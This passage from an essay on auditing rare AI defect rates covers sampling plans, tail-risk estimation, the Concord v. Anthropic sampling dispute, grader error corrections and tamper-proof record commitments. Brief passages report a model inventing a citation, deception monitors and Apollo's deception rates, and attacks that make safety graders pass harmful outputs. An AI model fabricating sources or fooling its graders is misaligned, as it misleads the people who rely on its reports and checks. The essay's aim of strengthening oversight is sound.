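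Suppose the classifier flags 100,000 of the month's responses, including 40 of the 50 severe defects. The auditor checks every flagged response and 1 in 20 of the rest, which makes about 595,000 checks. Each defect found among the unflagged responses counts as 20. On average, the auditor finds 0.5 defects among them and estimates 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 defects in total. The standard error is about 14 defects, compared with 28 for a simple random sample of the same size.

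This also makes the test fairer to the developer. The auditor has found 40 defects among the flagged responses, so it needs to show that there are fewer than 60 among the others. It can do so if its 1-in-20 sample of those contains no defects. The developer would pass 60% of the time, compared with about 20% with a simple random sample of 595,000.

The main danger is a type of defect that the classifier doesn't recognise. Suppose it was trained to find wrong doses, and it flags none of the 200 responses that month in which the model failed to mention an allergy. An auditor who checked only the flagged responses would find 40 defects and report a rate of 0.4 per 100,000, when the true rate was 2.5. The 1-in-20 sample of unflagged responses would contain about 10 of the missed defects, enough to reveal the problem. If the auditor checked only 1 in 1,000 to save money, it would have about an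 81% chance of finding none of them. If it found one, it would estimate 1,040 defects instead of 40.

A classifier therefore can't bring the number of checks much below 300,000 unless the auditor already has good reason to trust it, because otherwise the unflagged outputs need almost as large a sample as they would without a classifier. The developer is also a poor choice to supply the classifier. It may have used the same one to filter its outputs, in which case the defects that reached customers would be those the classifier misses.

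The auditor can also check fewer outputs by stopping once the result is clear. Abraham Wald developed the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. After finding d defects in n outputs, the auditor calculates d·ln(p₁/p₀) − n(p₁ − p₀), which compares how well the limit p₁ and the lower rate p₀ explain the results. To keep the chance of each error to about 5%, the auditor accepts the claim if the total falls to −2.94 and rejects it if the total rises to 2.94.

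With rates of 1 and 0.5 per 100,000, the auditor can accept after about 589,000 outputs if it finds no defects. Each defect it finds adds about 139,000 to that number. The auditor can reject if it finds five defects in the first 104,000 outputs. If the true rate is half the limit, the auditor checks about 1.7 million outputs on average, compared with 3.14 million under the fixed plan. If the true rate is a tenth of the limit, the average is about 680,000. An unlucky audit can run well past 3.14 million, so the auditor should set a maximum in advance.

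Stopping early is valid only if the auditor follows rules it fixed beforehand. A developer exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of getting a clean sample of 300,000 outputs. If it could keep commissioning samples until one came back clean, it would have about a 51% chance of getting one within 14 attempts. The auditor also has to check the outputs in random order. If it started with the first week of the month and stopped there, it would miss any problems that followed an update in the second week.

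### Estimating rare behaviour from the model

An auditor with access to the model can also generate new replies, rather than checking only those that customers received. In 2025, Wu and Hilton formalised the problem of estimating very low probabilities in language models, and several methods have appeared since.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a given prompt. For some prompts, harmful replies appear only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its proposed method, importance sampling, draws replies from a second model that produces harmful ones more often. Each harmful reply is weighted by P/Q, where P is the original model's probability of writing that reply and Q is the second model's. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies drawn.

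Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts and the second model does so once in 10. Among 1,000 replies from the second model, about 100 would be harmful, with an average weight of 1/10,000, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the weights were all similar, the standard error would be about 10% of the estimate. The auditor would need about 11 million replies from the original model to match that precision.

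The hard part is building a second model that is harmful in the same ways as the original. If the original model sometimes gives a dangerous dose but the second model almost never does, the estimate will usually leave out dangerous doses and, as with the classifier, the auditor won't be able to tell from the results.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the second model. It starts many replies with the original model and periodically shifts computation towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for the rare event. In methods of this kind, a promising partial reply might be split into ten copies, each with a tenth of the weight, so that the copying doesn't inflate the estimate. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related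 tasks, with both small and large models. The method needs a way to tell which unfinished replies are promising, so it would presumably help little with a defect that appears without warning in the last sentence.

Some methods estimate the probability of a rare event by approaching it in small steps, which breaks a small probability into larger ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could be the last of five stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before. A few hundred samples can give a fair estimate of each stage's probability. These methods are hard to apply to text directly, because changing even one word is too abrupt to count as a small step. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead searches a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

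It is uncertain how well any of this works in practice. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour and measures how well the examples cover the behaviour's different forms. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has found enough real examples and then trains the model on them. That baseline still requires a slow search for the rare examples. The benchmark also defines behaviours by text patterns, such as profanity or a switch of language, which a program can detect much more easily than a missing allergy.

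Most of these methods reduce the work of studying each prompt, but an auditor must still sample many prompts. If 1 prompt in 100,000 always leads to a severe defect and the others never do, an auditor that studies 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including one that causes the defect, however thoroughly it studies each.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to get around this by extrapolating. They estimate how likely each tested prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour and look at the highest probabilities. The highest probability rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, so they can forecast it for a much larger set. They report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, for behaviours that include helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. At that ratio, an auditor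 could test 10,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10 million, a month's traffic for the invented developer.

A forecast like this assumes that the untested prompts resemble the tested ones. It could fail if customers found a new use for the product, or if the behaviour depended on a phrase unlike anything in the tested prompts. I would trust it for deciding where an auditor should look, or for warning a developer before release, but certifying last month's rate still requires a random sample of that month's outputs.

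### The dispute in Concord v. Anthropic

A federal court in California has had to choose a sample size for chatbot records. Concord and other music publishers allege that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, copies the lyrics of about 500 of their songs, and they wanted to know how often users asked it for lyrics. Lyric requests are rare, as safety defects are, and the sample-size arithmetic is the same for both.

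The records covered six months from September 2023, and searching all of them would have been impractical. In its *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California therefore told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" that kept each prompt with its output. The court also barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample didn't represent the full six months. The two sides then couldn't agree on how large the sample should be.

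Anthropic proposed a sample of 1 million records. Chen (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic, based this size on a standard formula in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*: n = Z²(1 − p)/(p·E²). Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share of lyric requests, and E is the margin of error as a fraction of p. With p at 0.006% and E at 25%, the formula gives 1,024,365 records. Chen argued that statisticians widely accept a 25% margin for very rare events and that a larger sample would waste effort.

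The publishers accepted the 0.006% prevalence for the sake of argument but wanted a 5% margin of error, which required 24.5 million records. They argued in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) that 1 million records would miss rarer events that mattered to the case, such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to look up lyrics. They also objected to assuming a single prevalence for many different kinds of prompts. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused Claude of infringing on a massive scale but were now treating lyric requests as if they were as rare as lightning strikes.

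The margin matters so much because the estimate's precision depends on how many lyric requests the sample contains. If 0.006% of records are lyric requests, 1 million records would contain about 60 of them and 24.5 million would contain about 1,470. Cutting the margin to a fifth takes 25 times as many records. The same formula gives reason to doubt very precise published rates. If OpenAI had estimated its 99.9534% from a simple random sample, it would have needed about 7 billion outputs to be confident of the last digit.

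Anthropic's case for 25% suffered from a bad citation. One of the articles that Chen cited in support did not exist under the title and authors given. Latham & Watkins (2025), Anthropic's law firm, apologised and identified the real article, which is about margins of error for rare events. Claude had invented the title and authors while formatting the citation. Concord Music Group (2025) responded that the real article discusses margins from 10% to 50% and doesn't treat 25% as a settled standard. At the hearing, the judge called 25% likely "too large", according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*

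The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) set the sample size at 5 million records. The publishers' expert had testified that margins of error from 5% to 25% could be valid, and Chen had said 10% to 50%, so both accepted 10% to 25%. The judge struck the paragraph with the false citation and said that the episode had weakened the declaration's credibility. She chose a margin of about 11.3% to balance the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case. Because 11.3% is an odd figure, she may have started from a round 5 million and worked backwards. That would be reasonable, since no formula determines how much precision a lawsuit needs.

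The order split the sample equally between the 27 days before the lawsuit and the five months after it. This was a form of stratified sampling, so anyone estimating a rate for the whole period has to weight each half by its period's share of the traffic. Suppose the earlier period had 10% of the traffic and 12 lyric requests per 100,000 records, and the later one had 5 per 100,000. Pooling the two halves without weighting would give 8.5 per 100,000, but the true overall rate would be 5.7. The equal split would also widen the margin of error, from 11.3% to about 14.5% if the traffic split were the same and the rate were 0.006% in both periods.

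Anthropic also produced about 15,000 records found by searching for song titles and lyrics. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers pointed out that these were not a statistical sample. They were right that nobody could calculate a rate from them, because a search for lyrics will find lyrics however rare they are in ordinary use. Anthropic wanted to know how many of these records came from the publishers' investigators, and how often the investigators had failed to get lyrics. The court had already ordered the publishers to give those numbers for the random sample. An auditor would face the same problem if testers' attempts to provoke defects were mixed with ordinary traffic.

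Keyword counts can also mislead. Chen put the dataset at hundreds of millions of records, so at a rate of 0.006% it would contain fewer than 60,000 lyric requests. But the publishers' amended complaint alleges that the word "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records in nine days, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*. Either the assumed rate was far too low or most of those records weren't requests for existing lyrics. Some users wanted new lyrics, and the publishers' lawyer counted nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" ones over six months, The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence* reports. As late as October 2026, the judge hearing the main case complained that she couldn't get clear answers about these categories, Atkins (2026) reports in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

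### What a sample reveals

The 5 million records Anthropic disclosed were at most about 2.5% of the dataset. But a small share of the records can involve a large share of the users. If an auditor draws 1% of all records at random, someone who has sent 100 prompts has a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample. For the developer with 10 million responses a month, the zero-defect test samples 3% of the records, so a customer with 50 responses has a 78% chance of appearing in the sample.

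The court dealt with this partly through a March order that let Anthropic replace users' names and email addresses with codes, provided it kept a key. In May, the court accepted that Anthropic couldn't realistically redact millions of conversations one by one and let it mark them all as confidential. It gave stronger protection to detailed usage counts, which only the lawyers could see, but told Anthropic to relax restrictions on less detailed statistics.

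A sample size can indicate how large the full dataset is. The size of the dataset was under seal, but with the agreed inputs the formula gives a sample of 25.6 million records for a 5% margin, and the publishers asked for 24.5 million. If the difference came from the usual correction for a finite population, the dataset held roughly 570 million records. This is a guess, since the publishers may have had another reason for their figure. A developer that wants to keep its output volume secret should still avoid publishing a sample size that depends on it. The sample size in the simple acceptance plan doesn't depend on volume, so an auditor could report that it checked 3.14 million random outputs and found 14 severe defects without revealing the total number of outputs.

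Checking fewer outputs usually exposes fewer people's conversations, but oversampling suspicious outputs partly undoes this benefit. The 100,000 responses that the classifier flagged are likely to include many of the most sensitive conversations and those most useful to a plaintiff. The flagged set contains 40 severe defects, while a random sample of the same size would contain less than one on average.

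## Who decides that an output is defective

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor recognises every defect it sees. Real graders make mistakes, and when defects are rare, those mistakes can distort the estimated rate much more than a small sample does.

Suppose an auditor runs a grader over 1 million outputs that include 10 severe defects. The grader has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it also flags 0.1% of the acceptable outputs, or about 1,000. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 flagged outputs are defects. If the developer reported the flagged share as its defect rate, it would claim about 101 per 100,000 when the true figure is 1. Grading 10 million outputs wouldn't correct this error, because the grader would flag the same share of them.

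OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares finding such conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its figures significantly.

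### Correcting for the grader's errors

Rogan and Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper about medical tests. Call the true defect rate θ, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. The flagged share p consists of the defects that the grader catches and its false alarms:

p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

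θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p is 0.00100899, so the formula gives 0.00000899/0.899, or 1 per 100,000, which is right.

But the formula subtracts about 1,000 expected false alarms from 1,009 flags, so the estimate is accurate only if the expected number of false alarms is almost exactly right. If the specificity were actually 99.91%, the grader would flag about 909 outputs, and an auditor who assumed 99.9% would estimate −101 defects. If it were 99.89%, the auditor would estimate 121. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, warns that a result below zero is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. The estimate of 121 is more dangerous because it looks plausible, so an auditor is more likely to accept it.

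Bristol Vaccine Centre, whose software makes the same correction for disease tests, notes that exact error rates are very hard to obtain. Here, measuring the specificity precisely enough to estimate the number of defects to within 5 would require people to grade about 190 million acceptable outputs. Even if the auditor knew both error rates exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance between batches of a million outputs. That variation alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 35 defects, when there are only 10.

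The correction works well when defects are common. If 5% of outputs were defective, the same mistake about specificity would change the estimate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

A grader's error rates can also change with the model it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures graders by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. On biology questions, the grader Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one can make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. An auditor should therefore measure the grader's error rates again whenever the developer releases a new model.

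### Having people regrade some outputs

People can remove most of the false alarms by checking the flagged outputs. At two minutes each, one person could check all 1,009 in about 34 hours and would confirm 9 defects. Dividing 9 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives the correct total of 10. This estimate no longer depends on the specificity, and a modest error in the sensitivity changes it only slightly. An auditor who assumed 80% would estimate 11. A large error still matters, because if the grader caught only 20% of defects, 9 confirmed ones would mean about 45 in total.

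The same calculation applies to a published rate if the developer gives the grader's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real defects. AEI, a think tank, reports a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84% for a monitor that OpenAI used to look for deception in its models' written reasoning. OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's responses. If that is the share the monitor flagged, the corrected rate is 2.1% × 0.81/0.84, or 2.0%. The correction is small because the false alarms and the misses almost cancel out. They wouldn't cancel on traffic where deception was much rarer, since a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

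People also have to regrade a random sample of the unflagged outputs to find out what the grader misses. As with the classifier used for sampling, that sample has to be large. In the example, people would have to check about 259,000 of the roughly 999,000 unflagged outputs to rule out 10 or more missed defects with 95% confidence. The two-stage design therefore saves a lot of work in checking for false alarms but much less in checking for misses.

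Prediction-powered inference is a more general method for combining many machine grades with a few human ones. The auditor runs the grader on all the outputs and has people grade a random subset. In the version Fiedler describes, the estimate is H + λ(G − g), where H is the defect rate that people find in the subset, G is the share of all outputs that the grader flags, and g is the share of the subset that it flags. The weight λ determines how much the machine grades affect the estimate, and the auditor chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

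Suppose people find that 4% of the subset is defective. The grader flags 6% of the subset but only 5% of all outputs, which suggests the subset was slightly worse than average. With λ at 1, the estimate is 4% + 5% − 6% = 3%. With λ at 0, the estimate ignores the grader and stays at 4%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method held up much better than the Rogan-Gladen correction as graders got worse, but it needs new human labels for every model.

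It also helps little with very rare defects unless the auditor chooses the subset carefully. If people graded 1,000 random outputs from the original million, they would probably find no defects, and the grader would have flagged about one of the 1,000 by mistake. With λ at 1, the auditor would estimate 1,009 defects if the subset contained no false alarms, 9 if it contained one, and −991 if it contained two. The weighted sampling from the classifier example makes better use of people's time.

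### How well models grade safety

Auditors will still need models for most of the grading, but recent studies have found that those models err in different directions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with human graders on 200 responses. The model and the humans agreed on 93%, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements the model passed a response that the humans considered unsafe. In *SARSteer* (2025), the model grader missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model under test had clearly refused and then discussed the dangerous topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining the danger.

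That grader's specificity was therefore about 86%. At that rate, it would raise about 137,000 false alarms on the million outputs in the example. Ordinary traffic should be easier to grade, since most of it has nothing to do with danger, but an auditor would have to measure the grader's specificity on it.

Readers also have to check the denominator of a published error rate. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its grader and describes this as missing 1 in 10 violations. The 9.6% is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply about 195 real violations, so the grader missed about 13% of them.

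Raw agreement can be even more misleading. In the million-output example, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect grader 99.999% of the time. A milder version of this problem appears in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Six model graders judged responses about regulated advice, such as financial advice, and about automated decisions. They agreed about 74% of the time on whether an English response was safe, but after correction for chance, their agreement was slightly below zero, no better than guessing. On violence and similar subjects, the corrected score was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement.

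Part of the disagreement was about the standard. One grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. It marked one response as safe in English but marked the Hindi translation as unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English version also lacked. A grader with this weakness could pass a medical summary that dangerously omits an allergy.

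The most discouraging results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four open safety graders with 6,642 human labels on responses to attempts to break models' safeguards. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. Another automated grader had already flagged all of these responses, and people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about false alarms under attack, but little about harmful responses that the earlier grader missed. The four graders it tested are also fairly old.

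More capable models do better as graders. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same 15,822 responses to harmful requests in Bengali. Claude marked 53.6% as unsafe and Gemini 50.0%, and they ranked the tested models almost identically. That is good enough for choosing the safer of two models, but it doesn't show that either grader could confirm a rate of 1 per 100,000, because their results differ by 3.6 percentage points, or 3,600 per 100,000. By contrast, the three graders in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), most of them smaller models, were unanimous on only about 22% of their labels.

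Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. In a sample of only 80 examples, *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that model graders gave final responses the same score as a person 86.7% of the time on a five-point scale, while pairs of people matched 84.3% of the time. OpenAI found that clinicians who rated responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses, chosen partly because automated graders disagreed about them, and still considered 108 ambiguous after settling their own disagreements. An auditor who has to classify each ambiguous output as defective or acceptable partly determines the rate, so the auditor should report how many outputs were ambiguous and what the rate would be if all of them counted as defective.

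### Testing a grader without seeing its code

An auditor that knows only a grader's verdicts can measure the grader's sensitivity, most directly by planting outputs the auditor already knows are defective. If the auditor mixes 200 of them into the developer's normal grading and the grader flags 180, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%. The auditor then removes the planted outputs from the count. It can measure specificity the same way with acceptable outputs, though not precisely enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

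This reveals very little to the auditor, who sees the grader's verdicts on the planted examples but none of the customers' data. The developer may learn more, because if it can recognise the planted outputs, it can see what the auditor considers defective and adjust its grader to catch those examples. The auditor therefore needs new examples each time, and they have to resemble real defects. If the auditor plants only glaring overdoses, it will overestimate how well the grader finds subtler defects, such as a missing allergy.

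Planted defects should go through the whole reporting process, because a grader can notice a problem that never reaches the published figure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe this happening at their company, Lumivate, which makes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

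In a batch of 220 conversations, the grader noted suspected bugs in 125. Most of these notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, but the scoring form's only categories were intent, brand voice and personalisation. The grader filed nearly all the notes under brand voice, including one about a test in which a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then confirmed the order anyway. The final pass-or-fail check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the software stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. No statistical correction could recover the true rate of quality defects from this check, because it would report zero whether there were 23 or 2,300. The company could have found this fault quickly by planting defects.

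Blind regrading tests the grader on real outputs by having people grade a sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, which could influence them. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) did this with one person and 185 responses, deliberately including extra unsafe ones. The person and the model grader agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Blind regrading exposes more than planting does because the auditor has to read customers' prompts and outputs. The developer can keep its grader secret, but if it sees the auditor's verdicts, it learns where they differ from the grader's.

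The auditor can also compare the developer's grader with an independent one. Suppose people confirm 40 defects flagged by the developer's grader and 50 flagged by the auditor's, with 20 on both lists. The developer's grader caught 20 of the auditor's 50, which suggests that it catches 40% of all defects and that there are 40/0.4, or 100, in total. People have to read only the flagged outputs. But both graders have to run on the same outputs, so either the auditor gets the outputs or the developer gets the auditor's grader, unless they use protected hardware.

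This calculation assumes that the two graders miss different defects. If both tend to overlook omitted allergies, their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that graders do share errors. Its graders were almost unanimous on some types of request and still consistently disagreed with people. One grader's accuracy fell to 17% on responses that the other three all got wrong. Using graders from different companies might help, but an auditor should still plant some defects that it expects both to miss.

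### Changing what counts as a defect

A developer can lower its rate by changing the definition of a defect, without changing its product or its grader. Suppose the developer with 10 million responses a month has 90 severe defects, meaning responses that could lead to serious injury. If it redefines "severe" as "could lead to death" and only 15 qualify, its rate falls from 0.9 to 0.15 per 100,000. It could get a similar result by excluding any response that tells the user to consult a doctor.

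Definitions also differ for honest reasons. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply with a harmful request, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. *Single Canonical Prompts* counted only responses with operationally useful harmful content. A bomb recipe that doesn't work would count as a defect in the first study but not in the second. The first standard makes sense for judging whether the model will comply with harmful requests, and the second for judging how much danger it creates.

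The choice of definition can greatly affect the measured rate. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that when Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, adopted a stricter definition of deception in one test environment, the measured rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%. Apollo averages its results over 24 environments. If this environment has the same weight as the others, the change alone cut GPT-5's overall rate from about 4.7% to the reported 2.46%. The new definition may well be better, and Apollo explained the change openly, so readers can take it into account when judging the lower rate.

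Developers should settle on a definition of a defective output before they see the results, and ideally give the auditor a dated copy. They can also report the rate under several definitions, which makes it much harder to advertise only the most flattering one. If graders record what is wrong with each output and how bad the consequences could be, the developer can use the same grades to calculate separate rates for all errors, errors that could cause serious injury and errors that could be fatal.

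Definitions should be allowed to change, since developers discover kinds of harm they hadn't considered. OpenAI warns that its mental-health measurements may change as it refines its categories, and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. A log of changes helps, especially if the developer grades one period's outputs under both the old and the new definition. If the reported rate falls from 0.9 to 0.15 but the old definition still gives 0.9 on the same outputs, a buyer knows that the product hasn't improved.

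Developers have a good reason to keep some of the criteria secret. If a harassment grader looks for certain phrases, people who know the phrases can ask for abusive text that avoids them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which attacks designed to fool graders made them pass every harmful output, and other research in which an apology at the start of a response shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. But the developer could exploit the same weakness by training its model to apologise more, which would lower the measured rate without making the responses safer. So the auditor, at least, needs to know the detailed criteria or be able to test them.

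A sensible compromise is to publish the definition and severity scale and show the detailed instructions and thresholds only to the auditor, who confirms that they match the published definition and scale. The case for secrecy also depends on the product. Nobody is trying to get a wrong dose past the grader of a hospital summary, so a company like Pieces would need another reason for secrecy, such as protecting its investment in the scale.

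### EY's assessment of Meta's figures

Meta has already had similar figures externally audited. Every quarter it publishes the prevalence of rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram, which is the estimated share of content views that showed a violation. Meta samples views and has at least two people label the content in each one, with a third deciding if they disagree.

This design is strong if reviewers make independent mistakes. If each has the sensitivity and specificity of the grader in the million-output example, together they would miss 2.8% of defects instead of 10% and raise about 3 false alarms instead of 1,000. The improvement would be much smaller if a confusing guideline led them all to make the same mistake.

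Meta announced a plan for an outside audit in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020) and chose the accounting firm EY. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) contains EY's opinion, dated 6 May 2022. EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and Meta's internal controls over them. The figures covered prevalence, how much content Meta acted on, the share it found before users reported it, appeals and restored content. Meta reported that hate speech on Facebook made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views, bullying and harassment 0.11% to 0.12%, and terrorist propaganda no more than 0.05%.

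Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned the people responsible. Meta says it gave EY full access to the necessary data and documents, and to dozens of employees. EY concluded that Meta's metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects" and that the controls were suitably designed.

The most important limitation is that EY's report gives no opinion or assurance on Meta's policies or on how Meta identified and labelled violations. EY checked that Meta had calculated its rates properly from its reviewers' labels, but gave no assurance that the labels were correct. If the reviewers had missed half of the hate speech in the sample, the true prevalence would have been about twice the published figure, and EY could still have given the same opinion. EY's opinion also excludes Meta's description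 of its methods, including the rule about two reviewers and a tiebreaker. According to that description, the prevalence figures don't cover every language or every part of the two platforms, although the parts they do cover account for more than 90% of views.

The process was also slow. Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023) shows that the testing lasted from October 2021 to March 2022, and the results came out 21 months after Meta's original commitment. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced the model. Sarang wrote that "no company should grade its own homework", and Meta promised to start reporting how accurate its enforcement decisions were. An auditor of an AI developer could go further than EY by regrading some of the flagged and unflagged outputs itself, without knowing which had been flagged.

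## Whether the records are complete and come from the deployed system

Even with a large sample, accurate graders and sound arithmetic, the estimated rate can be wrong if the developer left out records or the auditor tested a system that differs from the one the public uses.

### Gaps in the records

Suppose the developer with 10 million responses a month had 150 severe defects in one month. Its true rate is 1.5 per 100,000, so its claim of fewer than 1 is false. The table shows the rate an auditor who grades perfectly would find if one group of records were missing.

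| Missing records | Responses left | Severe defects left | Rate per 100,000 | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 150 | 1.5 | Every response that month |
| Customers whose data the developer doesn't retain | 6 million | 50 | 0.83 | Customers who let the developer keep their data |
| Chats that users deleted | 9.5 million | 90 | 0.95 | Chats that users kept |
| A voice product | 9 million | 80 | 0.89 | Text products |
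| Every week but the best one | 2.5 million | 15 | 0.6 | One good week |

Any one of these gaps would bring the developer under its limit, and each can arise without any intent to deceive. Some developers offer business customers contracts that bar storing their prompts and responses, and a hospital has good reason to want such a contract. But hospitals ask about drug doses more often than most users, so leaving out their records could remove many of the severe defects. The developer could grade these responses as it delivers them and store only the verdicts. The auditor couldn't recheck the verdicts, but it could test the grader by planting known defects.

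Deleted chats could make the reported rate too high or too low. A user who gets a frightening answer might delete the chat or keep it as evidence. A dishonest developer could also delete chats itself and blame users. A regulator or contract could require the developer to log each deletion, with the date and who requested it but none of the content, so that the auditor can at least count the missing chats.

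A developer may exclude a product just because it is logged in a separate system, but could also exclude it because it performs badly. The time window is the easiest thing to manipulate. If a developer averages 100 severe defects a month and its product doesn't change, the best of 12 months would still have only about 84 by chance. A developer that picked its month afterwards could therefore advertise a false 16% improvement.

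The developer should therefore set the population and period in advance and report what share of its traffic the rate covers. Meta, for example, said its figures covered more than 90% of views. Buyers can then judge how much the missing traffic matters. In the example with 6 million retained responses, just 50 severe defects among the other 4 million, or 1.25 per 100,000, would make the claim false.

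### Committing to the records before the draw

A developer with complete records could still hand over a flattering sample, or rewrite an embarrassing record once it learns that the auditor wants to see it. A commit-then-sample protocol prevents both. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a version called NoCherry. They designed it mainly for private AI test sets, but the same steps would work for a month of responses:

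1. The developer computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if even one character of the record changes. It then hashes that code again together with a salt, a secret random string, so that nobody can guess a record's text and confirm the guess.
2. The developer signs the list of codes, along with the number of records, the share to be sampled and the future random draw that will pick the sample. This signed list is the cryptographic commitment. The developer registers it with several independent servers, which note when it arrived.
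3. A public randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds, publishes the number for that draw. Nobody could have known it when the developer registered the list.
4. A fixed formula combines the random number with the commitment to select the records. Anyone with the list can repeat the calculation.
5. The developer opens only the selected records by giving the auditor their contents and salts. The auditor recomputes the codes and checks that they match. If the developer can't or won't open a record, the audit fails.

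For the zero-defect test, the developer would open 300,000 of its 10 million records. Committing the records takes little computing. In tests by Karamuk and colleagues, a laptop salted and committed 100,000 items in a fifth of a second. The commitment took about 67 bytes per item, or about 670 megabytes for 10 million. A public list of commitments would reveal the developer's monthly volume, but the developer could publish a single hash of the list and show the list only to the auditor.

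The protocol has a loophole if the developer can make more than one commitment. It could reorder the same records a hundred times, register every version, and show the auditor only the one whose sample has the fewest unsafe outputs. With a hundred attempts, a developer exactly at its limit would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one sample of 300,000 with no unsafe outputs, and it could use its own grader to find that version.

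To close the loophole, the auditor and the developer agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and the servers reject a second commitment under that name. After the draw, the auditor queries every server for the commitment it holds, so the developer can't abandon an unlucky draw and claim that a server failed. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest and the auditor doesn't let the developer start again under another name. However, a real server failure also causes the audit to fail.

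*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes similar sampling for a network that runs AI models on many people's computers. Each job leaves a receipt in a public log that the operator can add to but not rewrite. A random number published after the logging deadline determines which jobs are audited, so anyone can check whether the operator skipped any of them.

### Records deleted before the commitment

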